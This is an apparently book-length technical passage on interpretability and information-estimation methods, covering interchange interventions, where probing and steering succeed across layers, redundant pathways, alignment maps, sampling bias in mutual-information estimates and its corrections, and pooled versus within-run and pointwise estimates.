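To test whether part of a network plays the role of a specific variable, researchers can use an interchange intervention, which replaces that part's state with its state for another input. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z, and the hypothesis that some location in it holds x + y. They run the network on (4, 5, 6) and record the state of that location, then run it on (1, 2, 3) but insert the recorded state. If the hypothesis is right, the output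 changes from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. The hypothesis must predict the output correctly for every pair of inputs, or for a large share of them if it is only approximately true. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) uses this share, called the interchange-intervention accuracy, to measure how well a hypothesis fits.

In the two-bit network, the first unit of layer 1 has value 0 for the original input, (0, 0), and 1 for the other input, (1, 1). After the swap, layer 1 is in state (1, 0) and the output is 1. This is the expected output if the unit holds A, since 1 XOR 0 = 1. If the unit held the target, A XOR B, the output would have been 0, the target for (1, 1). The table gives the results for all 16 ordered pairs of inputs.

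| Part swapped | Hypothesis | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| First unit of layer 1 | It holds A | 16 of 16 |
| First unit of layer 1 | It holds the target | 8 of 16 |
| All of layer 1 | It holds the target | 16 of 16 |
| All of layer 2 | It holds the target | 16 of 16 |

The first unit carries 0 bits about the target, but the swap shows what the network uses it for. The last two rows show a limit of the method. Swapping a whole layer in a feedforward chain always produces the network's output for the other input, so every layer passes the test for the variable that the network outputs. An interchange intervention can therefore distinguish layers only if it swaps only part of a layer's state.

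Geiger and colleagues applied the method to two networks that judge the logical relation between sentences. A BERT-based model with 88% accuracy partly followed the steps of a logical algorithm for the task. The other network, with 46% accuracy, showed no sign of doing so.

### Where probes succeed and where steering works

Recent studies have compared the layers where a variable is easiest to read with those where an intervention has the most effect. Most of them use steering, adding a fixed direction to the activations to push the output towards some concept. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, made this comparison for emotions in three models that accept text, sound and images. They trained probes to recognise an emotion from sound or images, then tested them on text. They measured the effect of steering by using a separate classifier to judge the emotion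 of the text each model wrote. They number the layers from 0.

| Model | Number of layers | Best layer for probes | Best layer for steering | Correlation across layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 | 20 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 | 0.36 |

The researchers had decided in advance that either of two results would show a mismatch between how easy a layer is to read and how easy it is to steer: a gap of at least five layers between the best layer for reading and the best for steering, or a correlation below 0.30 between the two measures. All three gaps were at least five layers, but none of the correlations was below 0.30. So the best layers differ, although layers that are easier to read also tend to be somewhat easier to steer.

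Wang and colleagues report that steering was about 26 times as effective away from the best layer for probes, but this figure exaggerates the difference because it compares steering at four layers with steering at one. In the Qwen model, steering towards joy at layer 27, the best layer for probes, raised the classifier's probability of joy by 0.02, no more than a random direction did. Steering at layers 10, 14, 18 and 22 together raised it by 0.55. Steering at layer 18 alone raised it by 0.15 (95% confidence interval from just below 0 to 0.31), about seven times as much as at layer 27. In MiniCPM, even steering at four layers had no clear effect, so that model's best layer for steering may mean little.

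They suggest that late layers are both easy to read and hard to steer because the model's next word is nearly fixed by then. In the Qwen model, the word for the target emotion typically entered the top 50 candidates at layer 23. If this explanation is right, steering works best at layers where a change can still spread through later ones, and those may not be the layers where the network normally uses the variable.

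Other studies also found that reading and steering call for different layers:

- In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering at a layer chosen for its probe accuracy did not change a language model's behaviour. The effect appeared at that layer but faded within a few layers. Steering at a range of layers did reach the output.
- *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses separate measures to choose a single layer for detecting a behaviour and a block of five for steering it, because the causal effect was spread over neighbouring layers.
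- *Line of Sight* (2025) reports that steering a model that reads images and text worked better in earlier layers. Setting the activations at all image positions to zero was catastrophic in early layers but had a negligible effect after layer 12. The study takes this to mean that the information had moved elsewhere by then.

A decoder taken from the network itself may better indicate whether the network uses a variable. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) applied language models' own output stage to the activations of each layer. For questions about geography, this gave the right answer at most 28% of the time, while a trained nonlinear probe was always right. The output stage's success tracked the models' own accuracy, and the study suggests that a model needs information in a form its output stage can decode to answer correctly.

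### Redundant pathways

Interventions may also fail to identify a single location. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. The input X is 0 or 1, and two internal units, A and B, each copy it. The output Y is 1 if at least one of the units is 1, so Y always equals X.

If a researcher sets A to 0, the output still equals X because of B, and the same is true the other way round. Each unit therefore seems not to matter when it is removed alone, but removing both leaves the output stuck at 0. Looking for the smallest sufficient part of the network does not help either, because A and B are each sufficient and swapping them leaves the network unchanged. Philosophers use the term overdetermination for an effect that has several causes, each sufficient by itself. If A and B were in different layers, on separate paths to the output, removing X from one layer at a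 time would suggest that the network uses it in neither.

Other interventions can show that A and B each influence the output. Setting A to 1 when X is 0 changes the output to 1, and so does setting B to 1. Interchange interventions also reveal the redundancy. If A alone determined the output, replacing its value with the one from another input would always produce that input's output. This works for three of the four pairs of inputs but fails when the original X is 1 and the other is 0, because B keeps the output at 1. Replacing only B gives the same result, and replacing both works for all four pairs.

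Here the two pathways are known in advance. In a large network, pathways may be active only in some contexts, and nobody knows beforehand which interventions will separate them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concludes that the effect of intervening on a component is well defined, but that a large effect does not show that a mechanism is located there.

### Flexible alignment maps

If a variable is spread over many units, swapping individual units will miss it. Researchers can instead apply a reversible function, called an alignment map, to the layer state, swap one part of the result, and then reverse the function. They usually allow only linear maps.

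The choice of map can change where a variable appears to be. Layer 1 of the two-bit network has the state (A, B). An alignment map can rewrite this as (A XOR B, B), which is reversible because the two new values together determine A. Replacing the first value with the one from another input and converting back makes the output match that other input's target for all 16 pairs of inputs. With single units, the target appeared only in layer 2, but with this map, which itself computes XOR, it also appears in part of layer 1.

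Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted alignment map can match any network to any algorithm. One of these assumptions is that different inputs always produce different activations, which Nikolaou and colleagues proved for many language models.

Sutter and colleagues also showed this in practice. One task was to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom had lunch, and Tom gave the bill to" with the right name. In language models with random weights, which cannot do this, their maps reached an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%. They then repeated an earlier experiment in which a network judged whether pairs of items were equal. In the original experiment, the first layer was the easiest to match to the proposed algorithms, but this difference between layers disappeared when they used more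 powerful maps.

Researchers who test whether a network uses a variable must therefore decide how complex a function to allow, just as those who use probes must. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to weigh a map's complexity against its accuracy. But complexity did distinguish trained networks from random ones, since simpler maps were enough as training progressed.

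## Whether layers differ or only the estimation errors do

Researchers who compare layers usually estimate information from a limited number of trials, and an estimator can make larger errors on one layer than on another. Two layers with the same information then get different scores, and the difference can recur in every network they train. Sampling bias is the best understood of these errors, because neuroscientists have long had to measure information in recordings with few trials.

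### Why plug-in estimates are too high

Suppose a unit is on for half of the nouns and half of the verbs, so it carries no information about a word's class. In a small sample, it will almost always be on slightly more often for one class by chance, so the plug-in estimate of the information will be above zero. In another sample the difference may go the other way, but the estimate will still be too high, so the errors don't cancel. Averaging over many similar neurons therefore does not remove the bias, as Ince, Schultz and Panzeri (2015) point out in *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities*.

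They also trace the error to the two entropies in I(T;Y) = H(T) − H(T|Y). Small samples make a distribution look less even than it is, so both entropy estimates are too low. The error is larger for H(T|Y), because the entropy for each target value is estimated from only the trials with that value. The estimate of I(T;Y) is therefore too high.

Panzeri and Treves (1996), in *Analytical estimates of limited sampling biases in different information measures*, derived a formula for the size of the bias:

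bias ≈ [Σ R_y − R − (S − 1)] / (2N ln 2) bits

Here N is the number of trials, S the number of target values, and R the number of bins (distinguishable layer states) that can occur at all. R_y is the number of bins that can occur together with target value y, and the sum runs over the target values. If every bin can occur with every target value, the formula becomes

bias ≈ (R − 1)(S − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

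a result they credit to a paper by Miller from 1955. For the eight tests of the two-bit network described earlier, R and S are both 2 and the formula gives 0.09 bits, so the estimate of 0.19 bits was about twice as high as one would expect on average. If the layer and the target are independent, the bias is the whole of the expected estimate.

The formula is an approximation that requires every possible combination of bin and target value to occur many times. Ince and colleagues describe a simulation with 256 possible responses in which the bias became negligible only at 8,192 trials per stimulus, or 32 trials per possible response.

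The Panzeri–Treves correction subtracts the bias given by the formula from the plug-in estimate. This requires knowing how many bins can be filled, which is difficult. Counting only the bins that were filled makes the correction too small, because more trials might have filled others, while counting every bin makes it too large if some are never filled for certain target values. Panzeri and Treves therefore look for the number of possible bins that would best explain how many were filled. In a simulation with 16 stimuli and 16 bins, reducing the bias to a few per cent of the true value took about 256 trials per stimulus without the correction and about 16 with it.

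### Two layers that carry no information

Suppose a researcher trains 20 networks and compares two layers in each, using 100 trials per network. The target has two values, and neither layer carries any information about it. The researcher sorts one layer's activations into 4 bins and the other's into 16.

| | 4-bin layer | 16-bin layer |
|---|---|---|
| True information | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Average plug-in estimate | 0.022 bits | 0.108 bits |
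| Standard deviation between networks | 0.018 bits | 0.040 bits |

The averages, 3/(200 ln 2) and 15/(200 ln 2), come from the simpler formula. The standard deviations follow from the known result that, for independent variables, 2N ln 2 times the estimate has approximately a chi-squared distribution with (R − 1)(S − 1) degrees of freedom.

A paired t-test divides the average difference between the layers, here 0.087 bits, by its standard error. If the two layers' estimates are independent, the differences have a standard deviation of √(0.018² + 0.040²) ≈ 0.043 bits, and the standard error over 20 networks is 0.043/√20 ≈ 0.0097. The result is t ≈ 9, and a value this large would occur less than once in a million experiments if the expected difference were zero. The test correctly detects a systematic difference between the estimates, but the number of bins causes that difference.

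This result persists with more data. With 80 networks, t rises to about 18. With 10,000 trials per network instead of 100, the difference shrinks to 0.0009 bits, but t stays at about 9 because the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor. The only sign of a problem is then the small size of the difference in bits.

### Layer properties that change the error

Layers of a real network differ in several ways that can produce such a bias. The most obvious is width, because each added unit multiplies the number of joint states. Ten units with 4 bins each have over a million possible states, so 100 trials may well produce 100 different ones. Each state then occurs with only one target value, so the state appears to determine the target. If the target has two equally common values, the estimate will be close to 1 bit, even if the values came from coin tosses. A narrow layer would get a much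 lower estimate with the same random values.

With fixed-width bins, the scale of the activations also affects the estimate. If each bin is 0.25 wide, activations between 0 and 1 fill 4 bins and activations between 0 and 4 fill 16. Multiplying a layer's activations by four would therefore turn the 4-bin layer of the example into the 16-bin one, even though the layer's information is unchanged.

Saturation has the opposite effect. A tanh unit at its extremes fills only two bins, while one that uses its whole range might fill 30. With 100 trials and a two-valued target, the formula gives a bias of 0.007 bits for the saturated unit and about 0.2 bits for the other. (The larger figure is rough, since each of the 30 bins gets only about three trials.)

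In sparse layers, where most units are zero on most inputs, the few positive activations may be scattered over many rarely occupied bins, for which the formula is unreliable. Setting the boundaries so that every bin holds the same number of trials does not solve this. If 90% of a unit's activations are zero, the zeros must all go in one bin, so a researcher who asks for four bins gets at most two for that unit, but all four for a unit in a dense layer.

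Researchers often project a layer onto a few directions before they measure it, and the number of directions they keep also affects the bias. With 4 bins per direction, one direction gives 4 states, two give 16 and three give 64. A common rule is to keep enough directions to explain, say, 90% of the variance. The number of directions this takes generally differs between layers, so the bias does too.

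Neuroscientists face the same problem when they compare neural codes. A neuron's spike count takes few values, but the pattern of its spike times can take very many. Ince and colleagues warn that spike timing can therefore seem important when it is not. *High Stimulus-Related Information in Barrel Cortex Inhibitory Interneurons* (Reyes-Puerta, Kim and colleagues, 2015) reports that spike counts of neurons in rat cortex carried 0.044 bits on average about which whisker the experimenters had moved, while spike patterns carried 0.11 bits. Each pattern covered ten time steps, so 1,024 patterns were possible, but there were only about 200 trials per whisker. The researchers corrected for the bias, and neurons that rarely fire produce far fewer than 1,024 patterns, but some of the difference could still be bias. Their comparison of cortical layers is more reliable, because inhibitory neurons in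 layer 4 were the most informative about the whisker's location with both spike counts and patterns.

### How the estimators compare

Other estimators avoid some of the problems of binning but have errors of their own.

| Estimator | How it works | Why its error can differ between layers |
|---|---|---|
| Binning | Counts how often each combination of bins and target values occurs | Layers fill different numbers of bins |
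| Nearest neighbours | Uses distances between samples to judge how densely they cluster | Layers have different numbers of dimensions, and large activations dominate the distances |
| Gaussian copula | Replaces each unit's activations with their ranks, converts these to a normal distribution and calculates information from means and covariances | Means and covariances miss some kinds of dependence, and tied values distort the ranks |
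| Neural lower bounds | Train a network to distinguish real pairs of layer state and target from mismatched pairs | Some layers are harder to learn from, and high values hit a ceiling |
| Compression before estimation | Reduces each layer to a few dimensions, then applies another estimator | The reduction may discard more relevant information in some layers |

The most direct way to compare estimators is to test them on data whose true information is known. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) did this with nearest-neighbour estimators, neural lower bounds and generative estimators, which learn a model of how the data are distributed, and found "no universal winner". In low dimensions, nearest-neighbour methods were more accurate than neural lower bounds, particularly when the true information was high, and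 took less computing. Nearest-neighbour methods were too slow for raw images, but one of them did very well on features that an image classifier had extracted. The generative estimators worked best with many dimensions and high information, but they needed the most data and tended to overestimate the information when they had too little data.

Foresti and colleagues passed simple data through invertible functions, which leave mutual information unchanged, and every estimator did considerably worse than on the original data. Layers of a network can likewise hold the same information in differently shaped distributions, so the estimates may differ even when the layers match in dimension, scale and number of trials.

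Neural estimators can also fail on discrete data. *Discrete Bridges for Mutual Information Estimation* (2026) tested several of them on variables with known mutual information, using 10,000 training samples. Most began to fail early as the number of dimensions or categories grew. The exception was the method the paper proposes, so an independent test would be more convincing.

The Gaussian copula avoids the problem of scale because stretching a unit's activations does not change their ranks. Roberts, Äijälä and colleagues (2026), in *Broadband synergy versus oscillatory redundancy in the visual cortex*, used it to measure how well brain signals distinguished two kinds of image. However, the method can miss information completely. Suppose a layer has three independent units, each equally likely to be positive or negative, and the target is whether an odd number of them are positive. The layer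 determines the target, so it carries 1 bit. But the units' means and covariances are the same for both target values, so the estimate is zero. Lorenz (2025), in *Multivariate information theoretic methods for the analysis of neural network function*, includes a simulation in which a Gaussian approximation fails for neurons that fire few spikes. Sparse layers, which have many zeros, could cause a similar problem.

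Neural lower bounds are popular for large layers, but sample size limits how much information they can establish. Without further assumptions about the data, N samples can guarantee only about log₂ N bits, or 10 bits from 1,000 samples. Some methods have an even lower limit. InfoNCE, which the robot study used to choose layers, cannot exceed the logarithm of its batch size, or 7 bits for a batch of 128. These limits hardly matter for part of speech, which has much lower entropy. They matter more for information about the whole input, because layers that carry more information than the limit would all look the same.

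Neural estimators can also underestimate the information in one layer more than in another, which is a more serious problem for layer comparisons. In *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) tested pairs of 500-dimensional variables that shared 4 bits of information. They recovered the 4 bits from as few as 256 samples when the shared information lay in 10 underlying dimensions, but when they spread it over 100 or 500, the estimates remained far too low even with about 100,000 samples. A layer that concentrates its information in a few dimensions can therefore look more informative than one that spreads the same amount over many.

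They found something similar when estimating how much information two noisy photographs of the same kind of object share. When the estimator was trained directly on the photographs, its estimates were still rising at about 100,000 samples, but they levelled off quickly when a pretrained image classifier processed the photographs first. By the data-processing inequality, the classifier cannot have added information, but with limited data its output would appear to contain more than the photographs do. This could also be why InfoNCE estimates rose with depth in some of the robot models.

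Compressing the data before estimation is meant to make the problem small enough for simpler methods. *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (Butakov, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2023) applies this approach to a five-layer classifier of handwritten digits. The researchers added a little noise to each layer, since the information about the input could otherwise be infinite, and reduced every layer to the 4 directions with the most variance. They then estimated the information with a nearest-neighbour method. They had first tested the approach on artificial images with known information. It worked well there, but the same kinds of estimator failed completely without compression.

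However, they also prove that compression can lose any amount of information. It keeps the directions with the most variance, which may not be the ones that carry information about the variable. Suppose the four directions kept in one layer reflect the thickness and slant of a digit, and a fifth distinguishes 3 from 8. The compressed layer loses that distinction. The next layer might amplify the fifth direction enough for compression to keep it, and information about the digit would then appear to rise between the layers. Keeping four dimensions in every layer makes the estimation problem more similar across layers, but it doesn't ensure that each layer loses the same amount of information.

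### Shuffle subtraction

A simple way to correct for bias is to randomly reassign the target values among the trials and calculate the information again. Shuffling destroys any real relationship, so the information that remains estimates the bias. *Bursting Neurons in the Hippocampal Formation Encode Features of LFP Rhythms* repeated this 100 times for each cell and subtracted the average. In the earlier example, this correction would remove about 0.022 bits from the 4-bin layer and 0.108 bits from the 16-bin layer, and the false difference would disappear.

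The method works less well when a layer does carry information. *Adaptation towards scale-free dynamics improves cortical stimulus discrimination* reports that it slightly underestimates high values. Panzeri and Treves explain that this happens because shuffling can pair any bin with any target value, including pairs that never occur in the real data, and so can overestimate the bias.

Shuffle subtraction can create a difference between two equally informative layers. Suppose both layers determine a two-valued target exactly, so each carries 1 bit, but one has two states, one for each target value, and the other has 16, eight for each value. With 100 trials, the plug-in estimate averages about 0.99 bits for both. Shuffling gives an estimated bias of 0.007 bits for the first layer and 0.108 for the second, so the corrected values are about 0.99 and 0.88. For the 16-state layer, the full Panzeri–Treves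 formula gives the correct bias, (8 + 8 − 16 − 1)/(200 ln 2) = −0.007 bits, but only if one knows which states can occur with each target value.

Some researchers instead use the shuffles to standardise a score. *Efficient population coding of naturalistic whisker motion in the ventro-posterior medial thalamus* (Bale, Ince and colleagues, 2015) used recordings with different numbers of cells and trials, so the raw information values were not comparable. It expressed each value in standard deviations above the average of 1,000 shuffled values. This score shows how strong the evidence for a relationship is, but not how much information there is. If the 4-bin and 16-bin layers each had 0.1 bits of real information, they would score about 5.7 and 2.5 standard deviations, because the estimates for the 16-bin layer vary more.

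### Extrapolation to more trials

Another remedy uses the fact that the bias shrinks as trials are added. Quadratic extrapolation, as Ince and colleagues describe it, assumes that

plug-in estimate = true information + a/N + b/N²

To find the unknown quantities, a researcher calculates the information from all the trials, from two halves and from four quarters, averages the results for each size and fits the curve. For the 4-bin layer, the expected estimates are 0.022 bits from 100 trials, 0.043 from 50 and 0.087 from 25. They double each time the number of trials halves, so the curve correctly extrapolates to zero. For the 16-bin layer, a quarter of the data has only 25 trials for 32 combinations of bin and target, too few for the equation to hold. Short episodes have the same problem because each provides only a few trials.

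In *Correcting for the sampling bias problem in spike train information measures*, Panzeri, Senatore and colleagues (2007) compared several corrections and recommended combining one of them with a different kind of shuffling. This shuffles each neuron's responses across trials with the same stimulus, which removes correlations between neurons. Adding and subtracting terms calculated with and without these correlations cancels much of the bias, but would not change the estimate if data were unlimited. They found the combination unbiased even when the number of trials per stimulus only equalled the number of possible responses. Ince and colleagues note that it works well for weakly correlated neurons. Units in an artificial layer are often strongly correlated, so the result may not carry over to them.

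All these corrections add some random variation to the estimates. Ince and colleagues consider them essential for comparing amounts of information, but advise against them for testing only whether there is any. If there is no relationship, uncorrected estimates from the real and shuffled data have the same bias, so a test can compare them directly. This test is also more likely to detect a real relationship than one that uses corrected estimates.

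Abdelaleem and colleagues adapted extrapolation to neural estimators. They divide the data into between one and ten equal parts, estimate the information in each part and plot the averages against the number of parts. If the points lie close to a straight line, they extend the line to zero parts, which corresponds to unlimited data, and report the value there with an uncertainty interval. Otherwise, they report that the estimation failed. They tested the method on pairs of noisy images of the same handwritten digit, which share about 3.3 bits (log₂ 10). With 16,384 pairs, their estimate was 3.13 ± 0.12 bits.

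The extrapolated value can be wrong even when the estimates fall on a straight line. An InfoNCE estimate at its ceiling of 7 bits would barely change as trials are added, and the extrapolated value would also be 7 bits. The estimator's network can also be too small for the data, so Abdelaleem and colleagues enlarge it until the estimate stops rising. Doing this for only one of two layers adds another difference in how they are estimated.

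### Matching the layers

Researchers can also try to give both layers the same bias. Tafazoli and colleagues divided the spike counts of every neuron, in every visual area, into three bins with equal numbers of trials. Two uninformative neurons would then have similar biases, so a difference in the number of bins would no longer appear in a paired test as a difference in information. For layers of different widths, researchers can similarly sample the same number of units from each layer or project each layer onto the same number of directions.

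Using the same bins for every layer can still discard different amounts of information from each. Suppose that a unit in one layer takes the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 equally often, and the target is whether the value is even. Four bins preserve the unit's 1 bit of information about the target, but two bins, one for 1 and 2 and the other for 3 and 4, preserve none. If the next layer has a unit that is on only for even values, two bins preserve its full bit, so the target seems to appear for the first time in that layer.

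One safeguard is to repeat the comparison with different numbers of bins. *Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex* used three bins for its main analyses, which left at least nine observations for each combination of values, and found the same pattern of results with five, seven and nine bins. Panzeri and Treves suggest using about as many bins as there are trials per target value, which is roughly the most their correction can handle. If the same layer has the highest estimate at every setting, the choice of bins is unlikely to explain the difference, although the layers could still differ in how many bins occur with each target value.

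### Planting a known amount of information

Artificial data can reveal the combined effect of all these errors. Butakov and colleagues and Foresti and colleagues create such data by starting with simple variables whose mutual information is known and transforming them in ways that lose none of it. A researcher could use the same idea to check a comparison of layers:

1. Generate a signal that agrees with a two-valued target 80% of the time, so that it carries 0.28 bits.
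2. For each real layer, turn the signal into artificial layer states from which one can still recover it exactly. The states should have the same width, scale, proportion of zeros and correlations as the real layer, and anything added to the signal must be independent of the target.
3. Estimate the information in each artificial layer, with the same number of trials and the same settings as for the real ones.
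4. Compare the results. The true values are equal, so any systematic difference comes from the estimator.

If the artificial layers differ by 0.08 bits, a difference of 0.09 bits between the real layers is weak evidence that they carry different amounts of information. The estimation error can depend on how much information a layer carries and in what form, so subtracting 0.08 from 0.09 does not reliably give the true difference. Repeating the test with several planted amounts of information, including zero, shows how much the error varies.

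The check is more reliable the more closely the artificial layers resemble the real ones. Foresti and colleagues found that the difficulty of estimation depends on the distribution of the data, and that normally distributed data were the easiest. Artificial layers built from normal distributions could therefore make an estimator look more reliable than it is on real activations.

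## Trial-by-trial estimates against pooled estimates

The error in an information estimate depends on how many trials go into it, so researchers must also decide which trials to combine. They often describe this as a choice between "trial-by-trial" and "pooled" estimates, but these names cover three procedures:

- **Pointwise:** fit one model to the data, then calculate a score for every trial.
- **Within-run:** make one estimate from the trials of each episode or run, then average the estimates.
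- **Pooled:** merge the trials of all episodes or runs and make a single estimate.

The names of these procedures are easy to confuse. In *Stimulus information guides the emergence of behavior-related signals in primary somatosensory cortex*, Panniello, Gillon and colleagues (2024) recorded neurons in mice that were learning to locate a pole with their whiskers. They write that they measured information "on a trial-by-trial basis", but they calculated each value from one neuron's responses over many trials, then averaged the values over neurons and recording fields. This method is closest to the within-run procedure.

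In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) trained recurrent networks to act in environments that the networks could only partly observe, such as mazes. They then measured the mutual information between a network's memory and the probabilities that an ideal observer would give to each possible state of the environment. They pooled data from different episodes and time steps for each estimate.

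A pointwise score shows how much a single trial contributes. For mutual information, it is log₂ [p(y|t) / p(y)], which compares the probability of the target value given the layer state with its probability beforehand. The unit in the first mutual information example is on for 80% of nouns and 20% of verbs. When a noun turns it on, the score is log₂ (0.8/0.5) ≈ 0.68 bits. When a noun leaves it off, the score is log₂ (0.2/0.5) ≈ −1.32 bits, which is negative because the off state is more common for verbs. The average is 0.8 × 0.68 − 0.2 × 1.32 ≈ 0.28 bits, which is the mutual information.

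### How merging runs changes the information

Within-run and pooled estimates can differ even with unlimited data. Let K be a label for the run or episode that a trial came from. The pooled information is I(T;Y). The average within-run information, with each run weighted by its number of trials, is I(T;Y|K). The chain rule splits the information that T carries about Y and K together in two ways:

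I(T;Y,K) = I(T;K) + I(T;Y|K)

I(T;Y,K) = I(T;Y) + I(T;K|Y)

Setting the right-hand sides equal gives

I(T;Y|K) = I(T;Y) + I(T;K|Y) − I(T;K)

Suppose two networks each have a unit that distinguishes nouns from verbs, but the unit is on for nouns in one network and for verbs in the other. Each unit carries 1 bit about the word's class. In the merged data, the unit is on equally often for nouns and verbs, so the pooled information is 0.

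Now suppose that the target is always 0 in one run and always 1 in the other, and the unit matches it. The target doesn't vary within either run, so the information within each is 0 bits. In the merged data, the unit determines the target and carries 1 bit.

| | Opposite codes | Target constant within runs |
|---|---|---|
| Within-run information, I(T;Y\|K) | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Pooled information, I(T;Y) | 0 bits | 1 bit |
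| Information about the run once the target is known, I(T;K\|Y) | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Information about the run, I(T;K) | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Merging runs can raise the true information only if the mix of target values differs between runs. If the mix is the same, the within-run information minus the pooled information equals I(K;Y|T), which is never negative.

The within-run value measures what a decoder built for one particular network could read from a layer, while the pooled value measures what a single decoder could read from that layer across all the networks, without being told which network it came from. A claim that networks trained in a certain way encode part of speech in layer 8 is normally about the within-run value, because researchers don't generally expect separately trained networks to share a code.

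The same weights produce every episode of a single trained network. If an agent's goal stays the same throughout each episode, within-episode estimates are necessarily zero, so researchers have to compare episodes to find out whether a layer carries information about the goal. But the pooled information may then come from anything else that differs between episodes. The problem is worse with separately trained networks, whose weights also differ. A unit might be stuck at 0 in one network and at 1 in another because of their starting weights. If the target also happens to be 0 throughout the first network's run and 1 throughout the second's, the pooled information is 1 bit, although neither network responds to the target.

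Neuroscientists can merge different codes by accident. Electrodes often pick up several neurons at once, and the software that assigns each spike to a neuron can treat two neurons as one. Suárez-Barrera, Bayones and colleagues (2025) illustrate in *Efficient and reliable spike sorting from neural recordings* how this error can make the merged neuron look irrelevant to the task. Each of the two neurons may respond differently to two task conditions, but their combined activity can be nearly the same in both.

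### Why unit 5 need not match unit 5

Separately trained networks have different codes partly because the order of units in a layer is arbitrary. Swapping units 5 and 9, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the function the network computes. The random starting weights therefore determine which unit takes which role. According to *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026), a layer often learns essentially the same features in every run, and the runs differ mainly in which unit has which feature.

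Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, tested how well units correspond across separately trained networks. They trained four image classifiers that had the same design but different starting weights and reached nearly identical accuracies (58.65% to 58.84%). They then paired units in the same layer of two networks by how strongly their activations correlated over the validation images. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations close to 1 and the worst about 0.3, so some units had no close counterpart. Pairing by mutual information gave similar results.

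The match was best in the first layer and worst in the fourth. Merging runs would therefore tend to lose more information from the fourth layer, even after pairing the units. A pooled score could then fall from the first layer to the fourth even if no individual network showed that decline.

Researchers who need to merge runs can first align the units. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) describes each unit by its incoming and outgoing weights, averages these descriptions over runs, and reorders each run's units to match the average as closely as possible. It then recomputes the average and repeats the matching. Researchers who estimate mutual information separately for each network's whole layer do not need to align the units, because reordering them does not change that information.

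### The cost of short episodes

Within-run estimates avoid mixing codes, but each one uses fewer trials and so has more sampling bias. With 4 bins and 2 target values, the bias formula from the previous section gives 3/(2N ln 2) bits for N trials. This is 0.108 bits for 20 trials and 0.002 bits for 1,000.

Averaging many episodes does not reduce the bias, because every episode's estimate is too high by about the same amount. Suppose a layer carries no information about the variable, and we record it over 50 episodes of 20 trials each. The 50 estimates average about 0.108 bits, while a single estimate from all 1,000 trials is about 0.002 bits. Averaging does reduce random variation, so adding episodes makes the false 0.108 bits look more certain.

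Episode length can also change as an agent improves. If an agent learns to finish a maze in 20 steps instead of 100, and each step counts as a sample, the bias rises from 0.022 to 0.108 bits, so information about the target seems to grow with learning. Successive steps usually resemble one another, so 20 steps may contain less independent evidence than the formula assumes.

Bias corrections work less well when there are few trials, which is when the bias is largest. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Papadopoulos and Psannis, 2026) uses the Miller–Madow correction, which calculates the bias from the number of combinations of bin and target value that occur in the data. With 20 trials, it subtracts 0.108 bits if all eight combinations occur, but only 0.072 bits if one is missing by chance. Even when all eight are equally likely, at least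 one is missing in almost half of 20-trial episodes, so some bias remains on average.

### Pointwise usable information

Pointwise scores let researchers compare layers on individual trials without making a separate estimate for each short episode. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, introduced a pointwise version of usable information to measure how difficult individual examples are for a language model. Its formula, with a layer state t in place of their input text, is

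PVI(t→y) = log₂ g′[t](y) − log₂ g[∅](y)

Here g′ is a probe trained on the layer, and g is a probe from the same family trained without any input, so g learns only how common each target value is. Both are scored on held-out trials. The average PVI over these trials estimates the layer's usable information.

To compare two layers, a researcher trains a probe on each and scores both on the same trials. For both words in the table, the probe without input gives the correct class a probability of 0.5.

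| | Layer 4: probability of correct class | Layer 8: probability of correct class | Layer 4: PVI | Layer 8: PVI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.85 bits | 0.26 bits | −0.58 bits |
| Word 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | −1.32 bits | 0.68 bits | 2.00 bits |
| Average | | | −0.24 bits | 0.47 bits | 0.71 bits |

The difference is log₂ of the ratio between the two layers' probabilities, because the probe without input cancels out. Every trial therefore has a matched pair of scores, and a word that is equally hard to classify from both layers does not favour either. The individual differences also show that layer 8 helps with the second word and not the first, which could not be seen from the average.

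A single score can be negative even though true usable information cannot. Ethayarajh and colleagues found a score of −4.6 bits for the sentence "Wash you!", which the dataset labels as ungrammatical. BERT gave the correct label a probability about 25 times lower with the sentence than without it. The researchers considered some of the lowest-scoring examples mislabelled, so extreme scores are worth checking by hand.

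The scores are less reliable when there is little information to find. For a dataset of sentence pairs with plenty of usable information, correlations were above 0.80 between scores from different models and above 0.85 between scores from four differently seeded versions of BERT. For judgements of grammaticality, which had less usable information, the correlations between models were 0.40 to 0.65. The scores also depend on when training stops. With longer training, estimates of usable information fell well before accuracy did, because the models assigned lower probability to the correct answers before they started getting them wrong. If one layer's probe overfits more than another's, that alone may make the layers seem to differ.

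Pointwise scores depend on the data used to train the probes, so using them still requires a choice between within-run and pooled information. Ethayarajh and colleagues averaged the scores separately for each class of sentence pair and found, for example, 1.31 bits for contradictions and 1.06 bits for neutral pairs. They point out that these averages are not the usable information within each class, which would be zero because the label never varies within a class. Similarly, if the target is constant within each run, the scores from a probe trained on merged data can average 1 bit per trial in every run, although the within-run information is zero.

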